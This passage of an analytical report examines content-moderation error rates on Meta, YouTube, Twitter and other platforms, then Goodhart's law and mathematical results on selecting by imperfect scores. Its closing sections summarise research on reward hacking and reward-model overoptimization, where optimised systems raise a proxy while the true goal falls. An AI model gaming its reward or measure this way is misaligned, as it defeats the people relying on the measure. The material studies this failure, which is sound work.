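The overall error rate also depends on the mix of decisions. Meta took action on 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025 but only 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). If half the hateful conduct decisions were wrong and all the spam decisions were right, the combined error rate would still be below 0.5%. Account decisions can also dominate the combined rate. Trujillo and colleagues found that more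 than 75% of the records Meta filed in the EU's database in late 2025 concerned accounts.

Some reversals, such as the Appeals Centre's defaults, happen without anyone judging the original decision to be wrong. The European Commission reports that settlement bodies overturned 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025, but it did not separate defaults from reviewed cases. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta also restores posts when circumstances change, and it sometimes corrects its own mistakes before anyone appeals.

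The same caution applies to posts left up. The Centre's 70% is the share of selected complaints that were justified, not the share of all hate speech that platforms miss or the share of all remaining posts that are hateful.

### An audit of one day on Twitter

Estimating how much hate speech a platform misses requires a sample that doesn't depend on complaints. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) started with all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, collected ten minutes after posting. Three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets from this collection, in eight languages, using Twitter's hateful conduct policy. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

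Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% include tweets that users deleted themselves. Twitter had suspended the author in only 8.6% of cases. After the team controlled for other features of the tweets and their authors, hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than non-hateful tweets, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with neutral tweets, scams were 29 points more likely to have disappeared, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

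Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. Borderline labels probably don't explain the low removal rate, because Twitter did not remove tweets more often when the annotators agreed more strongly that they were hateful. The study can't show whether Twitter quietly reduced the reach of some tweets, but violent hateful tweets did not get less early engagement than comparable tweets.

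This was one day on one platform, before its change of ownership in late 2022, but two older estimates are even lower. In an earlier study of English-language tweets, 3.6% of the hateful ones were gone after a month, and leaked documents from Facebook put its removal rate for hateful content at about 5% in 2021.

### Error rates in the first harmonised reports

The first EU reports in the common format cover the second half of 2025. Very large platforms had to include the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems, overall and for each official EU language. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct.

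These three figures can reveal what kind of posts a company used to calculate them. If π is the share of violating posts in the test set and r is recall, then

accuracy = 1 − π · [(1 − r) + r · (1 − precision) / precision]

The first term in the square brackets counts missed violations, and the second counts innocent posts that the system flagged. Solving for π gives the last column of this table, while the other columns contain the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected:

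| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
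| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The results suggest that the companies tested their systems on very different sets of posts. Meta and YouTube seem to have used something close to ordinary content, where violations are rare. TikTok's figures imply that 96% of the posts in its set broke the rules, which might happen if the company tested only posts that its systems or users had already flagged. A system that flagged every post in such a set would have 96% precision and 100% recall, so TikTok's figures are very weak evidence of how its systems treat posts that follow the rules.

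Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all come from the same set of posts. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least 88%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have calculated them on different samples or averaged them across countries. Other companies may have done the same, in which case the shares implied by their figures are wrong too.

Facebook looks worst among the companies with plausible recall figures, but it may have used the hardest test. Its accuracy rounds to 100% even though it misses almost half of all violations, because it makes few mistakes on the huge number of harmless posts. YouTube's figures imply its systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violating posts by users but 9,996 of every 10,000 violating ads. The difference is so large that the company probably counted the two in different ways.

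The breakdowns by language, which could reveal where systems perform badly, are incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown.

Even the number of decisions is uncertain. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) promotes the new format partly because researchers can now check the reports against the DSA Transparency Database, to which platforms must send a record of each decision. Trujillo and colleagues did this for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules:

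| Platform | Actions in the report | Records in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |

Companies' reports and database records also disagree about automation. Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation, but the company marked none of its database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as manual, even though almost every decision came on the day the content appeared. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), an earlier study of 439 million records from 2023 and 2024, also noted that X's records contradicted its reports. Nobody can reliably compare the error rates of automated and human decisions while companies classify the same decisions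 differently in their reports and the database.

### YouTube's switch to automation in 2020

In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. Normally, reviewers checked the videos that the company's systems flagged, and they cleared millions of them every quarter. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) explains that the company could either remove less or let its systems remove videos without a check, and that it chose to remove videos without a check and accept more wrongful removals. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

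The company published only rounded percentages in that post, but press reports contain the counts. Removals come from MyJoyOnline and International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* (2020), and appeals and reinstatements from The Verge:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
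| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

If people appealed wrongful removals at least as often as correct ones, between 1.4% and 49% of the removals in the second quarter were wrong. This range is too wide to be very useful, but the change between quarters is more informative. The odds that an appeal succeeded roughly tripled, from 0.33 to 0.97, while the share of removals appealed hardly changed. If the ratio of the two appeal rates in the formula above stayed the same, the odds that a removal was wrong also roughly tripled.

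That ratio may have changed, however, because YouTube mostly stopped penalizing accounts when it removed a video without human review. This gave users less reason to appeal, and the effect may have differed between deserved and undeserved removals. The quarters also overlap slightly, because users have 30 days to appeal and some reinstatements follow removals from an earlier quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The report also states that a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles the appeal, so the reinstatements probably do reflect real mistakes.

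None of these figures measures the benefit of the extra removals, which may have protected children from many harmful videos. YouTube did not publish an estimate of how many violating videos its earlier approach would have left up. What people uploaded also changed during the lockdowns, so automation may not account for the whole increase in removals.

### Meta's narrower enforcement from January 2025

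In January 2025, Meta began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before removing a post.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that 10% to 20% of the millions of removals Meta made each day in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large-scale spam. Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the weekly number of mistakes there later fell by more than 75%.

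A platform can halve its mistakes by removing half as many posts with the same precision. If removing 1,000 posts produces 150 mistakes, removing 500 would produce 75. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell by 54%, from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and those for bullying and harassment fell by 35%, from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. We can't use these figures to tell how much of the claimed reduction in mistakes came from removing less, because they are worldwide and the claim covers only the United States.

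Precision is a better test because it doesn't improve automatically when a platform removes fewer posts. To estimate it, Meta has people relabel a sample of the posts it acted on. Two people may review the same post, and a third settles any disagreement, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

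The share of removals that were wrong thus fell from an estimated 10–20% in December 2024 to 8–9% in mid-2026. This improvement may be much smaller than the fall in the number of mistakes suggests. The comparison is rough, since Meta may not have covered the same decisions both times. Wrongful removals were still numerous in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta counted at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

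Precision says nothing about harmful posts that stay up. Meta tracks those through prevalence, which it described as stable for most rules, with violent and graphic content on Facebook as the main exception:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflows |
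| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled over the whole period, but changes in how reviewers label the samples make the early and late figures hard to compare. Meta also attributed an increase between April and June 2025 directly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. This is the clearest evidence from the company that reducing wrongful removals left more harmful content up. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in such posts in March.

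The small increases in prevalence are open to doubt because Meta also loosened its rules, which can lower the measured prevalence. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that they may hide much larger increases because a system that acts on fewer posts also detects fewer violations. This reason is weaker because Meta calculates prevalence from separate samples of what users see, not from its removals.

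### Independent studies of Meta's change

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied comments on the Facebook pages of 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. It collected nearly 8 million comments from the six months before and the six months after the change, and classified them with two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). These are the numbers of comments that the researchers judged to break Meta's rules, as reported in WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*:

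| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

The researchers applied Meta's current rules to both periods, so the looser rules can't explain the increase. A constant rate of classifier errors can't explain it either, unless the number of comments also grew a great deal. False positives could still inflate the totals, since wrongly flagging even one harmless comment in 2,000 as a threat would add about 4,000 to the count.

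The study had no comparison group of pages on which Meta's enforcement stayed the same. A new president and Congress took office in the same month as the change, which could have made comments angrier under any policy. If the researchers collected all the comments at the end, Meta and the page owners also had more time to delete the older ones. The increase is large enough to be worrying, but the study doesn't show how much of it the change in enforcement caused.

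According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta responded that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase in 2025. Both findings can be correct, because Meta's measure covers what all users see. Comments to 100 politicians are too small a part of that to affect the average, even if abuse on those pages quadruples.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, analysed 337,763 comments from 1 January to 7 April 2025 and reported a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic harassment on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress (The Jerusalem Post, 2025). Meta announced its policy change in early January, so the study has almost no data from before it. The user survey in 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy* has no earlier measurement for comparison. More than 90% of respondents were worried about increasing harmful content,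 but this is not evidence of how much more abuse they received.

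## Goodhart's law and selection on an imperfect score

A classifier's score can be a good guide to which posts break a rule until a platform or its users start acting on the score. This general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between measures of money and income had broken down, and those used as targets had broken down the most. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia entry, he calls this a humorous, throwaway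 line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article about audits of British universities. In one of her examples, the more everyone expects students to get a certain exam grade, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another.

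Campbell's law is about people's incentives. The more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Donald Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently.

These differences matter for moderation. Suppose that posts with an alarmed tone are false more often than calm ones. Under Goodhart's wording, this correlation should weaken once a platform removes posts for sounding alarmed. Under Strathern's wording, the classifier's score becomes a worse measure of falsehood. Campbell's law also covers damage to moderation itself. If a company judges reviewers by how few of their decisions are overturned on appeal, they have a reason to leave doubtful posts up, because authors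 appeal removals.

### Four ways a measure can fail

None of these wordings explains when a measure will fail or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its basic set-up, a regulator can't observe the goal and accepts everything whose measure is above a threshold, much as a platform acts on every post above a set score.

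Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high measure also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone and gets tall players, but not the best ones. Similarly, the highest-scoring posts on a platform will include many that the classifier happened to overestimate. This partly explains over-removal, since some innocent posts cross the threshold only because of an error. But regressional Goodhart doesn't make raising the threshold counterproductive. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, doing so increased precision from 31% to 95%. Engineers can also correct for this error by checking how many posts with a given score break the rule. That correction won't help if the company has deliberately chosen a low threshold or written a rule that is too broad.

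In extremal Goodhart, the measure relates to the goal differently at extreme values than at ordinary ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for. In moderation, a classifier might learn from ordinary posts that more slurs mean more hatred. A post with 30 different slurs then gets the highest score, although it may be a forum's list of banned words. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, which is harder to anticipate.

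Extremal Goodhart and drift both involve posts unlike most of the training data. Drift occurs because posts, meanings or rules change over time, whereas extremal Goodhart can occur in a fixed collection of posts, because a platform that acts on the highest scores selects the most unusual ones.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind. A more direct case is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which raises the measure without any learning. The platform did something similar when it treated its own removals of water warnings as proof of violations. Its precision was 94% by its own labels but only 40% in reality. Performative shifts, in which a classifier changes its own data, therefore closely match causal Goodhart.

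Shortcuts match causal Goodhart less closely. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), more informative answers are both longer and better, so a model that learns to reward length will also favour longer answers that are no better. House style is similar, because a careful newsroom may produce articles that are both sober and accurate. If a platform persuades publishers to adopt a sober tone, it gets more sober articles but not necessarily more accurate ones. However, Manheim and Garrabrant count this mistake as causal Goodhart only if somebody intervenes. If the platform merely selects articles by tone, they class the result as regressional or extremal. A classifier can also rely on a shortcut before anyone has acted on its scores, as the network trained on Reuters articles did.

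Adversarial Goodhart involves other people pursuing their own aims. Of the problems in this report, gaming is the closest match, and strategic classification is a mathematical model of gaming. Adversaries can also raise the scores of other people's posts. If a platform removes posts that many users report, a group can file false reports against its opponents, which would have achieved nothing before the platform used reports this way.

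Manheim and Garrabrant also describe "cobra effects", named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. If a platform paid users to report violations, some might post violations from second accounts and then report them.

The four kinds overlap. An author who calms the tone of a false post changes a feature without changing the truth of the claim, so the failure is both causal and adversarial. An author who uses bizarre spellings produces a kind of post that is rare in the classifier's training data, as in extremal Goodhart.

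### Selecting the highest values of a measure

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse selection mathematically. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy:

M = G + D

For example, G could be how harmful a post is on a continuous scale, M its score and D the error in the score. Their main results assume that D is independent of G, so that very harmful posts and harmless ones have the same pattern of errors. The noise-to-signal ratio e compares the spread of the two:

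e² = Var(D) / Var(G)

The correlation between M and G is then 1 / √(1 + e²). With e = 0.5, for instance, it is 0.89.

The platform keeps only the top share α of items by M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether M and G are still correlated among the selected items. They call Goodhart's law weak if optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful. In the strong case, M and G are negatively correlated among the selected items. This is over-optimisation, which means pushing a measure past the point where increasing it still serves the goal.

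The simplest case is one in which G and D both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. Let both have a mean of 0, and let G have a variance of 1 and D a variance of e². An item with measure m and goal g must have a discrepancy of m − g, and the likelihood of this combination is proportional to

exp(−g² / 2) · exp(−(m − g)² / (2e²))

This is largest where g² + (m − g)² / e² is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

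2g − 2(m − g) / e² = 0

and therefore g = m / (1 + e²). Since the likelihood is itself a bell curve in g, its peak is also its average:

E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + e²)

| Noise-to-signal ratio e | Correlation of M and G | Expected G if M = 2 | Expected G if M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With e = 1, half of any high measure is error on average. The expected goal still rises with the measure, so stricter selection always helps.

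The correlation among the selected items falls slowly. With e = 0.5, it is 0.89 among all items, 0.53 among the top 1% and 0.42 among the top 0.01%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it approaches zero roughly in proportion to 1 / √(ln(1/α)).

### When further selection stops helping or does harm

The results are different if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that G lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that D is exponential. The chance that D exceeds x is then e^(−λx), where e stands for the mathematical constant 2.718 and λ determines how quickly large errors become rare. Once the threshold m is above 1, an item with goal g passes with probability

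e^(−λ(m − g)) = e^(−λm) · e^(λg)

Raising m changes only the first factor, which is the same for every item. Fewer items pass, but the mix of good and bad ones stays the same. The average goal value therefore stops rising, which is the weak Goodhart's law.

Under a power law, very large errors are more common still. Suppose the chance that D exceeds x is (0.1 / x)⁴ for x above 0.1. At a threshold of 1.1, an item with G = 1 always passes, while one with G = 0 passes only if its discrepancy exceeds 1.1, a 1 in 14,641 chance. At a threshold of 2, the better item is only 16 times as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 5, about 2.4 times as likely. So the highest measures come mostly from huge errors, which can happen to any item.

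The next table shows the average goal of the selected items for each of the three kinds of discrepancy. All three have the same spread of D and the same overall correlation between M and G, 0.987. Without selection, the average goal is 0.50.

| Share selected | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
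| 0.001% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Under the power law, the average peaks at 0.95 when the platform selects about the top 5%. Stricter selection then lowers it towards 0.50, but never below. Nobody could predict these differences from the correlation alone.

The goal's distribution matters too. If extremely high goal values are more common than extremely large errors, the items with the highest measures are mostly exceptional, and the correlation between measure and goal among the top items approaches 1. If large errors are more common, selection eventually does harm, but it may have to be very strict first. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm began only when they selected about one item in four million.

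### The rule of thumb for the top 1%

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from these results, which is that it can be counterproductive to select a share smaller than e. In terms of the correlation ρ between M and G, the limit is

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, one should select at least about half of the items, and with 0.99, at least 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

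Hardly any measure of human behaviour is that accurate, but the rule makes the strong assumptions that the discrepancy is independent of the goal and has a thick tail, meaning large errors are fairly common compared with extreme values of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a much more lenient condition for normal distributions, under which a correlation of about 0.95 is enough for the top 1%.

The rule also gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the power-law example above, it puts the stopping point at the top 16%, although the average goal keeps rising until about the top 5%. Some of the paper's formulas use a variance of 1 for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct value is 1/12, so the constants in those formulas are unreliable. With the correct variance and a correlation of about 0.9994, the average goal under an exponential discrepancy would still be rising at the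 top 1%.

### When errors depend on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For normal distributions, let a be the variance of G, b the variance of D and c their covariance, which is positive if items with a high goal also tend to have a high discrepancy. If a is larger than b, then for high thresholds

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

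With c = 0, a = 1 and b = e², the factor is 1 / (1 + e²), as before. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, it is 0.80 for c = 0, 0.70 for c = 0.3 and 1.08 for c = −0.3. The dependence changes how much the goal gains from selection, but the goal still rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because the correlation among the top items disappears while the goal reaches its maximum.

The condition that a is larger than b matters because, if the errors vary more than the goal and c is very negative, the factor can be negative, and a higher M then predicts a lower G. In that case M was negatively correlated with G from the start and would have been a poor choice of measure.

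Dependence matters much more when large discrepancies are common. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, an item with a low goal is more likely to have a huge discrepancy. As the threshold m rises, the average goal of the selected items falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, in proportion to 1 / m^(b−1). Here b is a number that is larger when huge discrepancies are rarer, not a variance as before. If the smallest discrepancy is 1, the average goal at a threshold of 10 is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4 by this formula, compared with 1 without selection. Making huge discrepancies rarer therefore lowers the average goal in this example, the reverse of the pattern under independence, because a huge discrepancy is then stronger evidence that the goal is low.

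Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "strong" only for cases like this, in which the goal falls to its minimum. In the power-law table above, the goal only falls back to its average, so that case is weak by their definition but strong by the 2024 one.

In an even worse example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the average value of the goal can fall without limit even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal. This happens when huge errors are most common among the worst items.

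### How well the model fits moderation

A platform that removes its highest-scoring posts selects on a measure, but its target is usually yes or no. The model can be adapted by letting G be 1 for posts that break the rule and 0 for the rest. If π is the prevalence and f(D) is the relative likelihood of a discrepancy D, the odds that a post with measure m breaks the rule are

odds = π / (1 − π) · f(m − 1) / f(m)

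Suppose that 1% of posts break the rule. In this example, the normal discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.5, the exponential one has λ = 5, and the power law is the same as before. The share of posts that break the rule is then:

| Measure m | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 36% | 60% | 71% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 60% | 24% |
| 2.5 | 97% | 60% | 11% |

The same three patterns appear in the precision of removals. If the errors follow a power law, the removals with the highest scores have the lowest precision.

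A real classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so its error is bounded. Engineers can also stretch or compress the scale, which changes the apparent distribution of errors without changing which posts rank highest. The shape of that distribution therefore means little by itself when the target is yes or no. It is more useful to measure whether precision keeps rising, levels off or falls as the threshold goes up.

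The rule of thumb doesn't transfer well either, because how extreme the selection is depends on how many videos break the platform's rules. TikTok removed about 0.45% of the number of videos that users published in the second quarter of 2026. Taken literally, the rule of thumb would require a correlation of about 0.99999. But if 0.45% of videos break the platform's rules, a platform that removes 0.45% is trying to find all the violations, rather than a small fraction of them.

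Independence is the least realistic assumption, because a classifier's errors depend on what a post contains. Suppose a platform removes 700 posts that score above 0.5, of which 600 are hateful, so its precision is 86%. The 100 harmless posts include 50 by a charity that quotes slurs to document abuse, all with scores of 0.99. If only 60 of the hateful posts and none of the other harmless ones score above 0.98, raising the threshold to 0.98 leaves 110 removals and lowers precision to 55%. One kind of harmless post that the classifier confidently gets wrong is enough to cause this drop, even without a power law. The publisher labels discussed earlier produce such errors systematically.

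The model also leaves out the people who write the posts, who often apply more pressure to the score than the platform does. The platform only chooses among existing posts, while an author can keep rewording a harmful post in search of a low score, which amounts to optimising a measure of harmlessness. In the tests by Jian and colleagues, such rewriting roughly doubled the average evasion rate. A platform could find that precision rises steadily with the score and still miss these posts, because their scores are low.

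Companies also select when they choose which algorithm to deploy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm and rated each by a user's estimated satisfaction over 100 rounds. The estimate understated how strongly past recommendations would change the user's preferences. Across all versions, the rating had a 0.8 correlation with actual satisfaction. But the version with the highest rating, 61,099, produced an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best version reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems, because their model of the user was so simple. The simulation does show how a test on old data can mislead a company if the algorithm changes its users' behaviour, as a content classifier also can.

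### What a platform would have to measure

To find out which case applies, a platform would need to randomly sample posts from narrow score bands and check whether each one really breaks the rule. Labels from publisher ratings or past removals are unsuitable for this check because they may contain the same errors as the scores. The platform would need to oversample the highest bands, since an ordinary random sample would contain very few of those posts. With 400 posts per band, it could estimate each band's precision to within about 5 percentage points. Finding 400 posts in the top 0.001% would require a pool of 40 million.

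If precision keeps rising up to the highest band, selection on the score works as in the normal case. If it levels off, a stricter threshold lowers recall without improving precision. If it falls, the platform should send its highest-scoring posts to a reviewer instead of removing them automatically. The samples should also be large enough to compare topics, dialects and quotations within a band, since the band's overall precision can be high even if the classifier is confidently wrong about one group of posts. The accuracy figures in the DSA reports don't show outsiders how precision changes with the score.

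If the goal is a matter of degree, such as how harmful a post is, reviewers would have to rate posts on the same scale as the score. The platform could then study the distribution of M − G directly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that this is difficult because the largest errors are rare, the available samples are often biased, and it is hard to tell whether the errors are independent of the goal.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance at what point optimisation will start to do harm. They are writing about general-purpose AI systems, and fear that passing this point could be irreversible. A platform is in an easier position because it can raise a threshold in small steps, check a sample after each one and restore posts it wrongly removed. It would have to keep checking, however, because users respond to each new threshold and the posts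 in the highest band may be different a few months later.

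## Results on optimising incomplete and learned measures

People and programs can optimise a measure by repeatedly changing something to raise the measured value, rather than selecting among existing posts. Such changes can produce posts or decisions unlike any in the data on which the measure was tested. Two groups of theorems and a series of experiments with language models describe what can then happen to the goal.

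### When the measure leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a number of attributes that a person values. On a platform, these might be ad revenue, content diversity and the well-being of the community. They make four main assumptions:

- The total value, U, rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
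- The measure rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one.
- The optimisation continues until the measure is as high as the resources allow, or keeps rising if there is no maximum.

If the optimisation process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources to raise a measured attribute, so the measure would not yet be at its maximum.

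For example, suppose a moderation team has limited time. Let h be how much harmful content it finds and l how well it protects legitimate posts. Neither can fall below zero, and the time available limits them to h² + l² ≤ 100. The company values h + l but judges the team only on h. If the team always uses all its time, it moves through these states:

| Harmful content found, h | Protection of legitimate posts, l | Total value |
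|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 4.0 | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The measure works well at first, because near the start raising h by one point lowers l by only about 0.2 points. At h = 9, the same increase lowers l by about 2 points. The total therefore peaks halfway and ends below where it started.

The minimum of zero limits the loss in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total can fall below any level u if two further conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the possible states with a value of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, which can result from diminishing returns.

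In such a set of acceptable states, some state has the highest measure in the set. From there, the optimiser can still lower an omitted attribute and raise a measured one. The resulting state has a higher measure, so it must lie outside the set. A process that approaches the highest possible measure therefore has to leave the acceptable states.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens. It also assumes fixed limits on what is possible. A better classifier could let the team both find more harmful content and protect more legitimate posts, so a rising measure doesn't by itself indicate damage.

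### When a measure can reverse a ranking

A measure can also fail without omitting anything, if it gives the attributes the wrong weights. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe whatever path the optimisation takes. They compare policies, a term that here means rules by which a system chooses its actions. A reward function gives points for each action in each situation, and J(π) is the average total that policy π earns, with later points possibly counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

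J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

So moving from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone scores above the other two rooms together |
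| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom score above the kitchen alone |

These answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean rooms with some probability, the first pair becomes hackable. Suppose the robot cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often. The proxy reward rises by 0.1 and the true reward falls by 0.1.

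Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. Average reward is the sum of the points for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action, so it is linear and each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that are close to the best by the proxy.

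Unhackable proxies are easier to guarantee for a finite list of policies, such as a company's ten candidate algorithms. Skalse and colleagues claimed that a non-trivial one always exists if the list contains at least two different policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, and if the true reward differs between them, a proxy can only rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way or treat them as equal. Even under the corrected condition, the theorem doesn't show that the company is using an unhackable proxy, only that one exists.

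Unhackability is also a very strict standard. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the ranking of any two policies, even if no training process would reach them or their true rewards hardly differ. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

### A learned measure that people optimise too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how over-optimisation develops against reward models, which predict people's preferences. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

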